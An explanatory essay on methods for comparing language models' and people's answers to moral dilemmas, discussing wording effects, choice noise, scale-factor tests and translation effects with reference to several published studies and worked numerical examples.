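The trolley study *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* tested four OpenAI models in March 2026 on the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. Besides the original prompt, which only named the dilemma, there was a version with "No" before "Yes", one with a full description of the scenario, and one that replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". The table gives the share of "yes" answers in 100 runs per cell, leaving out the version with reversed answers:

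| Dilemma and model | "Should I", dilemma named | "Should I", dilemma described | "Permissible", dilemma named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 71% | 53% |
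| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 43% | 9% |

Most of GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 99% "yes" on the trolley problem came from a drop in refusals and unclear answers, so it may not reflect a change of moral view. In the original version, 69% of replies were refusals or unclear, and only 17% were "no". Among the clear answers, 14 out of 31 (45%) were "yes". Counting every reply other than "yes" as opposition would have produced an 86% majority against pulling the lever.

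The study attributes the refusals to the request for advice in "Should I". That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a full description also used "Should I" and got 100% "yes". Refusals seem to have occurred only when the prompt both asked for advice and gave just the dilemma's name. The study didn't test a full description with "permissible", so it can't show how the two changes interact.

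In 92% of runs on the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o mini answered that pushing the man was permissible, but it almost never answered that the user should push him. These answers are compatible, but they may also reflect a tendency to answer "yes", since the model kept answering "yes" to the trolley problem even in a version that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. Nine days earlier, the same model version had answered "yes" to the same prompt 30% of the time. If researchers test one wording in one week and another in the next, a change in the service can look like an effect of wording. They can avoid this by mixing all the wordings in a single session.

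*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied the type of question more systematically. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six models answered 1,296 prompts that asked "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" On average, they answered "yes" over 90% of the time when asked what is right or what "you" do, but only about 50% of the time when asked what people do. For example, when a best friend committed burglary, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people don't do it.

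Suppose 50% of people say they would report the crime, and a researcher compares this with a model's 90% for "Is it right?" The 40-point gap could exist even if people and the model agreed completely about what is right and about what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* cites Deutchman and colleagues (2024) for the claim that people's moral judgments differ from their own choices and from their predictions about others. The paper did not ask people all three questions, so it can't show whether these differences are as large in people as in models.

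The paper's only human data come from four annotators who judged 80 scenarios. Their answers followed nearly the same ranking as the models' predictions of human behavior. But the paper describes the annotators' task as deciding whether each case should be reported, which is closer to asking what is right than asking what people do.

Leaving out the request for a judgment also changes the results. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a post with no instructions, the replies usually offered support and practical advice. Only 9.2% blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2% when the prompt asked for a verdict. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 replies agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop. A model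 that offers support when given no instructions may still blame the narrator when asked for a verdict.

### Comparing the shifts

To find out whether a wording effect is specific to the model, researchers have to give the same versions to people and to the model. Let h₁ and h₂ be the human choice shares under two wordings, and m₁ and m₂ the model's. The difference of differences is

(m₂ − m₁) − (h₂ − h₁).

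Suppose that 60% of people would pull the lever under the first wording and 50% under the second, while the model's share falls from 85% to 60%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, and the difference of differences is

(60 − 85) − (50 − 60) = −25 + 10 = −15.

The rewording lowered the model's share by 25 points and people's by 10. The 15-point difference is a wording effect specific to the model. The 10-point drop they have in common doesn't change the gap.

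With other invented numbers, the same human shift can go with quite different results:

| Pattern | People | Model | Gap | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shift equally | 60% → 50% | 85% → 75% | 25 → 25 | 0 |
| The model shifts more | 60% → 50% | 85% → 60% | 25 → 10 | −15 |
| Only people shift | 60% → 50% | 85% → 85% | 25 → 35 | +10 |
| The gap changes direction | 60% → 50% | 65% → 45% | 5 → −5 | −10 |

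In the third row, the model is perfectly steady but the gap still depends on wording. Testing only the model would have missed this.

A difference of differences needs more data than a simple gap because it combines the sampling errors of four shares. In the example with the 15-point difference, 100 answers per cell give a standard error of about 9 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per cell, the standard error is about 3 points.

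Two wordings are also too few to show how large the gap usually is. Suppose six paraphrases of a dilemma give gaps of 25, 10, 22, 18, 12 and 21 points. The average is 18 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points due to variation between paraphrases. Reducing this uncertainty would require more paraphrases, not more runs of the same six.

Researchers should write the paraphrases before they see any results, so that they can't keep rewording a dilemma until a gap appears or disappears. Other people can then check that the versions describe the same facts. After this check, researchers should assign the paraphrases at random, both to people and to the model's runs. They should average results only across versions that pass the check and ask the same moral question. Answers about whether an act is permissible should be compared separately from answers about whether the respondent would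 do it. A translation is also a rewording, but checking it requires people who know both languages.

It may matter who writes the paraphrases. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two compromise or creative options to 307 dilemmas. People chose one of the added options 60% of the time when a person had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. For fifteen models, the rates were 41% and 82%. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of this difference. GPT-5's options may also have been better, although people didn't choose them much more often. Still, if a model writes all the paraphrases, its style could affect models and people differently. Researchers could check this by having people write half of them.

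The scale can also affect the conclusion. A fall from 60% to 50% among people is a change of −0.41 in log-odds. The same change in log-odds takes a model from 95% to about 93%, because percentages move less near the ends of the scale. The model therefore looks much steadier than people in percentage points, even though the two shifts are equal in log-odds. Researchers should report both measures, especially when the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

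## Scenario difficulty and choice noise

A 25-point gap can mean one thing on an easy dilemma and another on a difficult one, and a dilemma can be difficult in several ways:

- It can be a near tie for the respondent, whose reasons for the two courses of action are almost equally strong.
- It can divide people, even if each of them finds the answer obvious.
- It can be hard to follow, so that the respondent loses track of who dies under which option.

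Choice shares near 50% can occur because people disagree, as they do on assisted suicide, where many on each side have no doubt about their answer. They can also occur because almost everyone finds the options nearly tied, as in a choice between two strangers of the same age. A scenario with five characters on each side of the road may confuse a respondent even if one option is plainly better.

Researchers need a different measurement for each of the three kinds of difficulty. Ratings of the two options can reveal a near tie, asking the same people twice can show whether they really disagree with each other, and questions such as "Who dies in Case 2?" can detect confusion. Many studies report only consensus, the share of people who give the majority answer, which all three kinds of difficulty can lower.

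### How noise alone can produce a gap

A simple rule describes how a preference turns into a choice share:

P = σ(Δu/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here Δu is how much more strongly the respondent favors one course of action than the other, and s is the choice noise, or how loosely the answers follow that preference. The share is 50% when Δu is 0, and otherwise more noise moves it closer to 50%.

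Suppose people and a model favor diverting the trolley equally strongly, with Δu = 1. With s ≈ 2.47, 60% of answers favor diverting, and with s ≈ 0.58, 85% do. Noise alone has produced a 25-point gap. The size of this gap depends on the strength of the shared preference:

| Strength of preference (Δu) | Share with s = 2.47 | Share with s = 0.58 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
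| 0.25 | 53% | 61% | 8 |
| 1 | 60% | 85% | 25 |
| 2 | 69% | 97% | 28 |
| 4 | 84% | 99.9% | 16 |
| 8 | 96% | 100% | 4 |

The gap is largest for moderate preferences. It disappears at an exact tie, where both respondents choose each option 50% of the time, and almost disappears when the preference is overwhelming.

Noise can't change which of two options a single respondent chooses more often. If Δu is positive, the share stays above 50% however large s is. So noise alone can't explain why a model diverts in 60% of runs under one condition and 40% under another.

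A single choice share determines only Δu/s, the ratio of preference strength to choice noise. A share of 85% fits both Δu = 1 with s = 0.58 and Δu = 3 with s = 1.73. Researchers therefore can't tell from one dilemma whether a model has a stronger preference than people or follows the same preference more consistently.

### Disagreement inside the human share

The rule describes one respondent, while a human choice share combines many. That changes what noise can do.

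O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, studied how noise affects measured preferences between safer and riskier lotteries. Economists had measured these preferences by asking people either to choose between lotteries or to state what a lottery was worth to them. When the two methods gave different shares of people favoring the safer option, many concluded that people had no stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that if noise is symmetric, each person's probability of favoring the safer option must be on the same side of 50% under both methods, but the shares for a mixed population can be on opposite sides. Without further assumptions, the two shares can differ by up to 50 percentage points when nobody's preferences have changed.

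For example, suppose 60% of people slightly favor diverting the trolley (Δu = 1) and 40% are strongly against it (Δu = −10). With very little noise (s = 0.2), about 60% of answers favor diverting. With s = 2.47, the first group chooses to divert only 60% of the time and the second about 2% of the time, so the total falls to 37%. Noise makes people with a weak preference answer almost at random but hardly affects people with a strong one. A model with Δu = 1 and s = 0.58 would divert in 85% of runs, 48 points above the human share, although most people have exactly the same preference as the model.

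Noise may not explain most inconsistencies, though, and the share of people who choose each option is weak evidence either way on its own. Under their strictest assumptions, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments. But when they used data that linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments.

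Asking people the same question twice can help separate noise from disagreement. If everyone diverts with a probability of 60%, a person's two answers match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If six people in ten always divert and four never do, the answers match 100% of the time. A match rate of 80% would mean that (80 − 52)/(100 − 52) = 58% of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people. People may remember their first answer, so the second question should come after a delay.

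### Testing for a single scale factor

Dilemmas that vary several attributes offer a way around the problem that Δu and s are mixed together. Suppose the strength of a preference is a weighted sum of two attributes:

Δu = w₁ × (extra lives saved) + w₂ × (legal crossing).

An analysis of choices estimates w₁/s and w₂/s. The noise scale s divides both estimates, so it cancels in their ratio. If people and a model differ only in noise, a single scale factor must convert all the human estimates into the model's.

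In this invented example, both models differ from people by 17 points on the number of lives:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for one extra life | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimate for legal crossing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Saves the larger group by one, all else equal | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Saves the group crossing legally, all else equal | 55% | 65% | 86% |
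| Saves the larger group by one when only the smaller crosses legally | 55% | 65% | 35% |

Model A's estimates are all three times the human ones, so the same preferences with a third of the noise would explain all its gaps. No single factor explains Model B's gaps, because its estimate is 3 times the human one for lives and 9 times for legal crossing. Model B gives legal crossing more weight relative to lives than people do, which reverses the majority choice when the two attributes conflict. If the study had tested each attribute only by itself, Model B would have looked merely more decisive than people.

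Swait and Louviere, who studied consumer choice, described a formal test of this kind in 1993. The analyst first fits separate weights to the two groups, then fits one shared set of weights plus a scale factor for one of the groups, and checks how much the fit worsens. If the groups differ only in scale, twice the loss in log-likelihood (a measure of fit) follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of attributes. With two attributes, a value above 3.84 rejects the hypothesis that only the scale differs at the 5% level. For example, if the log-likelihood is −1,200 with separate weights and −1,203 with shared ones, the test value is 6, so the two groups weigh the attributes differently.

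If the single factor fits, the choices are no evidence that the model and people have different priorities. All of the model's preferences could still be stronger than people's, because stronger preferences and less noise have the same effect on choices.

The published Moral Machine figures for the GPT-4 family allow a rough version of this check. The table converts the choice shares into log-odds and divides the model's by the human ones:

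| Spared group | Human log-odds | GPT-4 log-odds | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 1.39 | above 2.94 | above 2.1 |
| More lives over fewer | 1.39 | above 2.94 | above 2.1 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.62 | 1.39 | 2.2 |
| Women over men | 0.20 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.20 | 1.10 | 5.5 |
| Fit over large | 0.41 | −0.20 | −0.5 |

A factor of about 2.2 fits the first three rows, so lower noise could explain much of why these models looked "uncompromising" on species, numbers and the law. That factor doesn't fit pedestrians, and no positive factor can produce the reversal on fitness. The factor for women is less certain and could be as low as 2.4, because the published values are rounded. The published values are also averages over many dilemmas and many people, and a habit of choosing one case could have shifted some of them. A proper test would need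 the individual answers.

### What a gap looks like when people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how the gap changes with consensus among people. They took posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and individual commenters' verdicts on whether the poster had behaved acceptably. The final set had 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each of ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The gap for a dilemma was the absolute difference between the model's and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

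The best OpenAI models had an average gap of 0.25. A panel that drew its answers from all the models had a slightly smaller gap, 0.22. The models' answers were close to people's when consensus was between 0.9 and 1, but when consensus was near 0.5, the gap rose to 0.34 for the OpenAI models and about 0.3 for the panel. On these divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

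Russo and colleagues conclude that alignment gets worse as people disagree more. Their numbers look less striking next to what simple respondents would have scored:

| Consensus | Always gives the majority answer | Always gives the minority answer | Two identical sources, 32 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
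| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

A respondent who always gives the majority answer has a gap of 1 − consensus. This gap grows as consensus falls, even though the respondent sides with most people on every dilemma. Russo and colleagues describe their consensus groups as almost equal in size. If consensus is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, this respondent's average gap is 0.25, the same as that of the best OpenAI models.

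The last column shows the difference expected by chance. If people and a model had the same 50% probability of saying "acceptable", two samples of 32 would still differ by 0.10 on average. This average is the standard deviation of the difference, √(2 × 0.25/32) = 0.125, multiplied by √(2/π) ≈ 0.8.

The gap of 0.34 near a consensus of 0.5 is over three times what chance would produce, so the models' shares really differed from people's. But a respondent who always gives the same answer to a given dilemma would show a larger gap, 0.50, so greater decisiveness would be enough to explain the models' gap.

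Stronger evidence of different values would be a model that sides with the minority when consensus is high. If a model gives one fixed answer per dilemma and agrees with the majority on a share a of dilemmas with consensus c, its average gap is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

At a consensus of 0.9, the gap is 0.10 if the model always agrees with the majority, 0.18 if it agrees on 90% of dilemmas and 0.26 if it agrees on 80%. On evenly divided dilemmas, where the consensus is 0.5, the gap is 0.50 whichever side the model takes, so the dilemmas with the largest gaps are the least informative about values.

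Consensus estimated from 32 judgments is also uncertain. If people are evenly divided on a dilemma, samples of this size will show a consensus of 0.57 on average, because one side will usually be ahead by chance. Researchers can keep this error out of the comparison by using half the human judgments to sort the dilemmas and the other half to measure the gap.

Wording may also have contributed to the gap. The commenters had read the original posts, while the models read versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to remove the forum's language so that the models wouldn't recognize the posts. The researchers kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o mini never identified as coming from the forum. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, a similar rewrite changed about a fifth of models' verdicts.

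Separate evidence comes from Russo and colleagues, who sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned and 35.2% of those that people mentioned. This may show that models consider a narrower range of values, but a few models asked repeatedly would probably repeat themselves more than thousands of commenters would. The researchers reported that alignment improved by 64.3% when they gave the models varied value profiles drawn from people's reasons. That fits the view that much of the difference came from missing variety.

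### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), people and models decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The dilemmas varied only a few attributes, which makes it easier to separate decisiveness from priorities. In the first experiment, the patients in each of 14 pairs differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model went through the series 60 times at a temperature of 1, with its earlier answers still in its context.

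Among people, 17.31% of answers went against the group's majority choice. For the eight models in the comparison, the figure ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B (2 of 840 answers) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If all the pairs were equally difficult, these figures would make the models between 1.7 and 3.9 times as decisive as people in log-odds. These ratios overstate the difference in noise, because the human figure also includes lasting disagreements between people.

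Dickerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that comparing one model with a whole population is unfair. They reply that many users may consult the same model, so it matters whether its answers represent the range of human views. This is a good reason to measure the spread of a model's answers, but it doesn't make a narrower spread evidence of different values, since any one person would also give a narrower range of answers than a crowd.

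Some other results are harder to attribute to noise. When patients differed only in number of dependents, most people favored the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer.

A second experiment combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health into eight patient profiles, and compared how 289 people and the models ranked them. All the models agreed with people on the best two and worst two profiles. But people gave age priority over drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people could favor an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. These differences resemble those of Model B in the invented example, which agrees with people on each attribute but weighs the attributes differently. A single scale factor can't account for the reversed priorities, because it can't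 change the order of two weights.

The researchers also compared clear cases with contested ones. Models closely matched people in the clear cases, where usually more than 90% of people agreed. In several contested cases, most models chose the patient that most people had rejected. Dickerson and colleagues take this as evidence of stable differences rather than noise. The direction of the differences supports this interpretation, since models gave more weight to the expected years of life gained and people gave more to waiting time. But when people are almost evenly divided, even a slight difference in weights can lead a model to choose the other patient, so the reversals show that priorities differ but not that they differ by much.

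### Refusing to choose

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin. People used it in most scenarios, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. The researchers also tried the options "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models rarely chose any of these, though the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

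Indecision differs from noise, since a respondent who chooses the coin every time is consistent. Without the coin option, the same respondent might look like one who answers at random.

The models almost never chose to flip a coin, which suggests that their one-sided answers don't come only from the lack of a neutral option. The answers could reflect firm preferences or a trained habit of giving a definite recommendation. That habit can't be universal, because GPT-4o, one of the models in the kidney study, readily took the neutral option in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

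Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions from 132 people. The models never expressed indecision before training, but often did afterwards. However, over 60% of their indecisive answers were on dilemmas where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person was indecisive. A model can therefore learn to be indecisive as often as people are without being indecisive about the same dilemmas.

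The training results also give a rough idea of how predictable people are. When the only options were the two patients, the best trained model predicted 76.67% of people's later decisions. A decision tree, a much simpler method fitted to the same data, predicted 77.56%. Some of the remaining quarter is probably noise and some reflects differences between people, so a perfect match with individual human answers isn't a realistic standard.

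### Uncertainty in earlier models

Models were already decisive on hard cases in 2023, when Scherrer, Shi and colleagues tested 28 models that developers have since replaced, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. The researchers wrote 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three ways of asking with two answer orders.

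A model's answers might split evenly for two reasons. The model may be uncertain in every form of the question, or it may be certain within each form but change its answer between forms. To tell these apart, Scherrer and colleagues measured how uncertain a model was within each form and how well its answers agreed across forms.

Most models chose the sensible action in the easy scenarios and were uncertain in the hard ones. Three small OpenAI models instead split their answers on easy scenarios, because they were certain within each question form but chose different actions in different forms. Small models from Google and BigScience were also exceptions, but they were uncertain in every form.

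Seven models had clear preferences even in the hard scenarios, with an average split of about 80 to 20. They included GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, which were among the most capable at the time. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have caused these clear preferences.

The study can't show whether these models were more decisive than people, because it didn't measure what share of people chose each option. It also grouped dilemmas whose options are nearly tied with dilemmas that people disagree about. One high-ambiguity scenario was about helping a terminally ill mother to end her life. Four of the models strongly preferred to refuse, and many people would be just as certain that they should help or that they should refuse.

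### When the text is hard to follow

A model that misreads a scenario can produce a gap without weighing any values. To check for this, Oh and Demberg kept the same instructions but gave their models self-driving-car scenarios with no dilemma, where the car could either kill the pedestrians or swerve and kill nobody. A model that could follow the task should spare the pedestrians in every version of the prompt.

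Oh and Demberg report that the models were highly accurate across the reworded prompts, although some small models still followed the option labels. They conclude that the models understood the task and that their inconsistency on dilemmas came from difficulty weighing several moral values at once.

The check rules out a complete failure to follow instructions, but it leaves two other explanations open. The first is a reading error that only appears in longer scenarios. In each case of a real dilemma, the model has to keep track of which group dies and which survives, while the non-dilemma has only one group. This simpler text might never reveal mistakes like PaLM 2's statement that sacrificing the larger group would save lives.

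A closer check would keep both groups but make one option better in every respect. For example, the car could kill either three pedestrians crossing on green or one crossing on red, so that sparing the three both saves more people and favors those crossing legally. Researchers could also ask the model who dies under each option before asking it to choose, and analyze only the dilemmas where it answers correctly.

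The second explanation is that the same position or label effect is present in both easy and hard scenarios but changes the answer only when the model's preference is weak. The model could then be accurate on easy scenarios and inconsistent on hard ones without having any special difficulty with conflicting values.

### Why format biases are largest near ties

Huang extended the choice rule to include this kind of bias. For two forms of a question that differ in one irrelevant feature, the shares that favor the greater-good course are

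p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s).

Here θ is the stance derived from the model's ratings, and the susceptibility m is the size of the irrelevant feature's effect, in the same units as θ. Huang calls s decisiveness, although a smaller s means a more decisive model.

With m = 0.4, the difference between the two forms would be as follows:

| Stance θ | s = 0.05 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
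| 0 | 100 points | 58 points | 22 points |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 37 points | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 0 points | 15 points | 17 points |

The push is equally strong in every cell. It decides the answer at a tie, where nothing opposes it, but does not change the answer when the stance is strong. This difference is largest in a very decisive model, whose answers reverse completely at a tie and hardly change elsewhere.

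Unlike a format bias, differences in noise produce no gap at an exact tie. Researchers can tell the two apart by plotting the gap against the strength of the model's stance. A peak at the tie suggests a format bias, while a peak at moderate preferences suggests noise.

Huang's fits give a different explanation for each of three average yes/no biases near zero:

- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had an estimated m of −0.03 for the pull of the answer word. Since 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near ties for this model, a large pull would probably have shown up. The margin of error still allows values from −0.12 to 0.09.
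- Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near a tie. The fit suggests that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option were working against each other.
- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had s = 0.03, so it was nearly always certain, and the data put only loose limits on m.

All the models ran at a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Unlike temperature, s describes how the model's word probabilities depend on its stance. Huang checked this with two open models, and turning on reasoning roughly halved s, from 0.270 to 0.145 in one and from 0.295 to 0.129 in the other. For a model with θ = 0.2, the first drop would raise its choice share from 68% to 80%. Reasoning could therefore widen or narrow the gap with people by 12 points without changing the model's stance.

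The fit assumes that the push is equally strong in both directions and that a model with no stance would split evenly without it. Some of the estimates show only the direction of the push. When Huang refitted m and s to the ten new dilemmas for Claude Haiku 4.5, both estimates were very uncertain. Their ratio stayed at about −1.1 for the answer word but changed from −0.91 to −0.68 for position. A comparison with people would also need human ratings.

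### Estimating preferences and noise together

Real respondents can also depart from their preferences in ways that a single noise parameter doesn't cover. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated several of these departures at once, using language models that played three games in which self-interest can conflict with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. The analysis combined preferences over the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment with separate parameters for the decision process, including imprecise choices, repeated actions, short-sighted planning and lapses (occasional choices that ignore the outcomes entirely).

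Abels and colleagues found that estimating preferences and decision errors together in strategic games improved predictions of choices not used to fit the model. Estimates from one game also helped predict behavior in the others, but preferences from 15 established tests did not consistently predict behavior in the games. The preference estimates don't carry over to moral dilemmas, but the method of estimating preferences and errors together does.

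Lapses matter for the scale test in particular. If a respondent answers at random in a share λ of trials, the choice share becomes

P = (1 − λ)σ(Δu/s) + λ/2.

With λ = 0.1, even the strongest preference produces a share of only 95%. Suppose people and a model have identical weights of 4 and 0.4 for two attributes, with s = 1, but only people lapse. Lapses lower people's shares from 98.2% to 93.4% on the first attribute and from 59.9% to 58.9% on the second. An analysis that ignores lapses would estimate people's weights as about 2.6 and 0.36, a ratio of about 7 instead of 10. With enough data, the scale test would then wrongly show that people and the model have different priorities.

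Researchers can estimate λ, the share of answers that are random, from dilemmas in which one option is better in every respect. If respondents understand the text and 5% still choose the worse option, about 10% of all answers are probably random, because random answers would fall on the better option just as often. Including λ in the analysis would correct the weights before anyone compares their ratios.

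## Translation and language effects

A translation rewords a whole dilemma at once, and the model may also know the second language less well. If a model answers a dilemma differently in Chinese than in English, or comes closer to people in one of the two languages, any of these could be the reason:

- A translation artifact: the translation changed the scenario's content or moral force, so the model answered a different question.
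- Weaker comprehension: the translation is accurate, but the model misreads scenarios in that language more often.
- A language effect: the content is the same and the model understands it equally well, but it still leans differently.
- A different human reference: the model answers alike in both languages, but researchers compare it with two populations that disagree.

Translation can change how blameworthy a person seems. In one Reddit post, the poster complains about a sister-in-law who "lives at home" while the mother-in-law pays many of her bills. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give a literal rendering of the Chinese version, in which the sister-in-law is around sixty and still "lies flat" in the mother-in-law's home. "Lying flat" is Chinese slang for giving up on work and ambition, so the Chinese sentence suggests that she is idle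 as well as dependent. Even if her age comes from another part of the post, the slang adds a criticism that the English sentence lacks. A model that blames her more in Chinese may therefore be applying the same values in both languages.

### The Moral Machine in other languages

Two studies from 2024 gave self-driving-car dilemmas to models in several languages and compared their answers with human data from the Moral Machine. Developers have since replaced those models, so the studies are more useful for their methods than for describing current models.

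Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, built the MultiTP dataset by writing 460 short dilemmas in English and translating them into 107 languages with Google Translate. The dilemmas covered six of the Moral Machine's attributes, and each appeared with the options in both orders. The prompt ended with the words "it should save", so that the model only had to complete the sentence.

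*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) used only the ten languages of the Moral Machine website, so it could reuse the website's translations. Native speakers translated the added instructions.

| | Jin and colleagues | Vida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 107 | 10 |
| Dilemmas per language | 460, each in two orders | 6,500 |
| Translation of the dilemmas | Google Translate | The Moral Machine's own |
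| Human comparison | Countries, matched to their main languages | Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries |
| Models analyzed | 19 | 7 |

Jin and colleagues checked the MultiTP translations by asking crowd workers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much of the original meaning each one conveyed. They received 169 responses covering 44 languages, 11 of which had only one rater. The average rating was at least 3 in 39 languages, but Polish got 2.3 from its single rater. English averaged 4.5, and if its raters were comparing English sentences with identical copies, any rating below 5 must be rater error.

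The English dilemmas contain only 61 different words, so a bilingual reader could quickly check nearly all the vocabulary in a translation. But a single mistranslated term affects many dilemmas in the same way. If "large man" became "fat man" in one language and "tall man" in another, every fitness dilemma with that character would change, and adding more dilemmas of the same kind wouldn't average out the error.

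Jin and colleagues measured each model's distance from people as Takemoto did, but with six choice shares instead of nine AMCEs, so the distance can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). Llama 3.1 70B was the closest at 0.55. GPT-4o mini was the furthest at 1.45, mainly because it chose the same side almost every time. Answers also varied by language in all 19 models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, always spared humans over pets in most languages, but did so less consistently in a group that included Amharic, Georgian, Hausa, Somali and Yoruba.

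These answers are harder to compare with people's answers, because the models' answers are grouped by language and people's are grouped by country. A model's single set of Spanish answers is compared with people in Spain, Mexico and Argentina. If the model seems closer to people in Mexico than to people in Spain, the difference comes entirely from how people in the two countries answered.

The human respondents also mostly didn't answer in the same language as the model. The Moral Machine website offered ten languages, so for more than 90 of the 107 languages, the matching respondents must have used a different one. People in Georgia, for instance, couldn't have answered in Georgian.

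Vida and colleagues avoided this problem but grouped the languages coarsely. They assigned each language to the cultural group with the most countries where it is official. This left Spanish as the only Southern language, so any oddity in the Spanish translation would look like a cultural difference. For every model, the languages grouped differently from the countries in the human data.

Vida and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B tended to spare pets over humans, fewer people over more, lower status over higher, and passengers over pedestrians. They describe some of this behavior as immoral. But all four preferences are the reverse of typical human ones, which suggests a misunderstanding. The instructions were to "choose one of the two scenarios", and the model may often have named the group it would save instead of the outcome it preferred. In MultiTP, where the question was whom the car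 should save, Llama 3 70B spared humans in 94% of choices and the larger group in 83%.

The reversal was weaker in the Eastern languages on number of lives, status and relation to the car. If the model misunderstood the instruction less often in those languages, it would seem to have different values in them.

### When a model understands one language less well

Misreading can make a model look more like people. Suppose a model spares humans over pets in 95% of the dilemmas it understands, and in some language it answers 30% of dilemmas at random. Its share in that language is then

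0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%.

People's share in the Moral Machine data was about 80%. The model would be 15 points from that share in the language it understands well, and less than 2 points from it in the language it often misreads.

One of the main findings from MultiTP is that a language's number of speakers has practically no correlation with a model's distance from people's preferences (between −0.07 and 0.09). Jin and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that models don't serve speakers of smaller languages worse. But random errors could reduce the distance in those languages by pulling a model's extreme preferences towards 50%. The number of speakers is also a poor measure of how well a model knows a language, since some languages with few speakers have a lot of text online.

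In Vida and colleagues' study, 38% of Arabic sessions were invalid, compared with 1% of English ones. Some models answered in Korean or Chinese characters instead of typing "1" or "2", and safety filters blocked some prompts. The remaining answers may therefore cover a different set of dilemmas in each language.

Evidence from newer models also shows an advantage for English. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in six languages. The current version of the paper includes models from 2026, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. One of its datasets has moral judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. The best scores for matching each language's own majority judgments were as follows, on a measure called weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match:

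| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Scores were also higher in English than in Chinese on a dataset that was originally in Chinese, although they were highest in Russian. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the human judgments can be the main explanation. The separately collected judgments support this, but the scores still don't show whether the models misunderstood Hindi or understood it and disagreed with Hindi speakers. Hindi speakers may also have disagreed more with each other, which would make their majority judgment harder to match.

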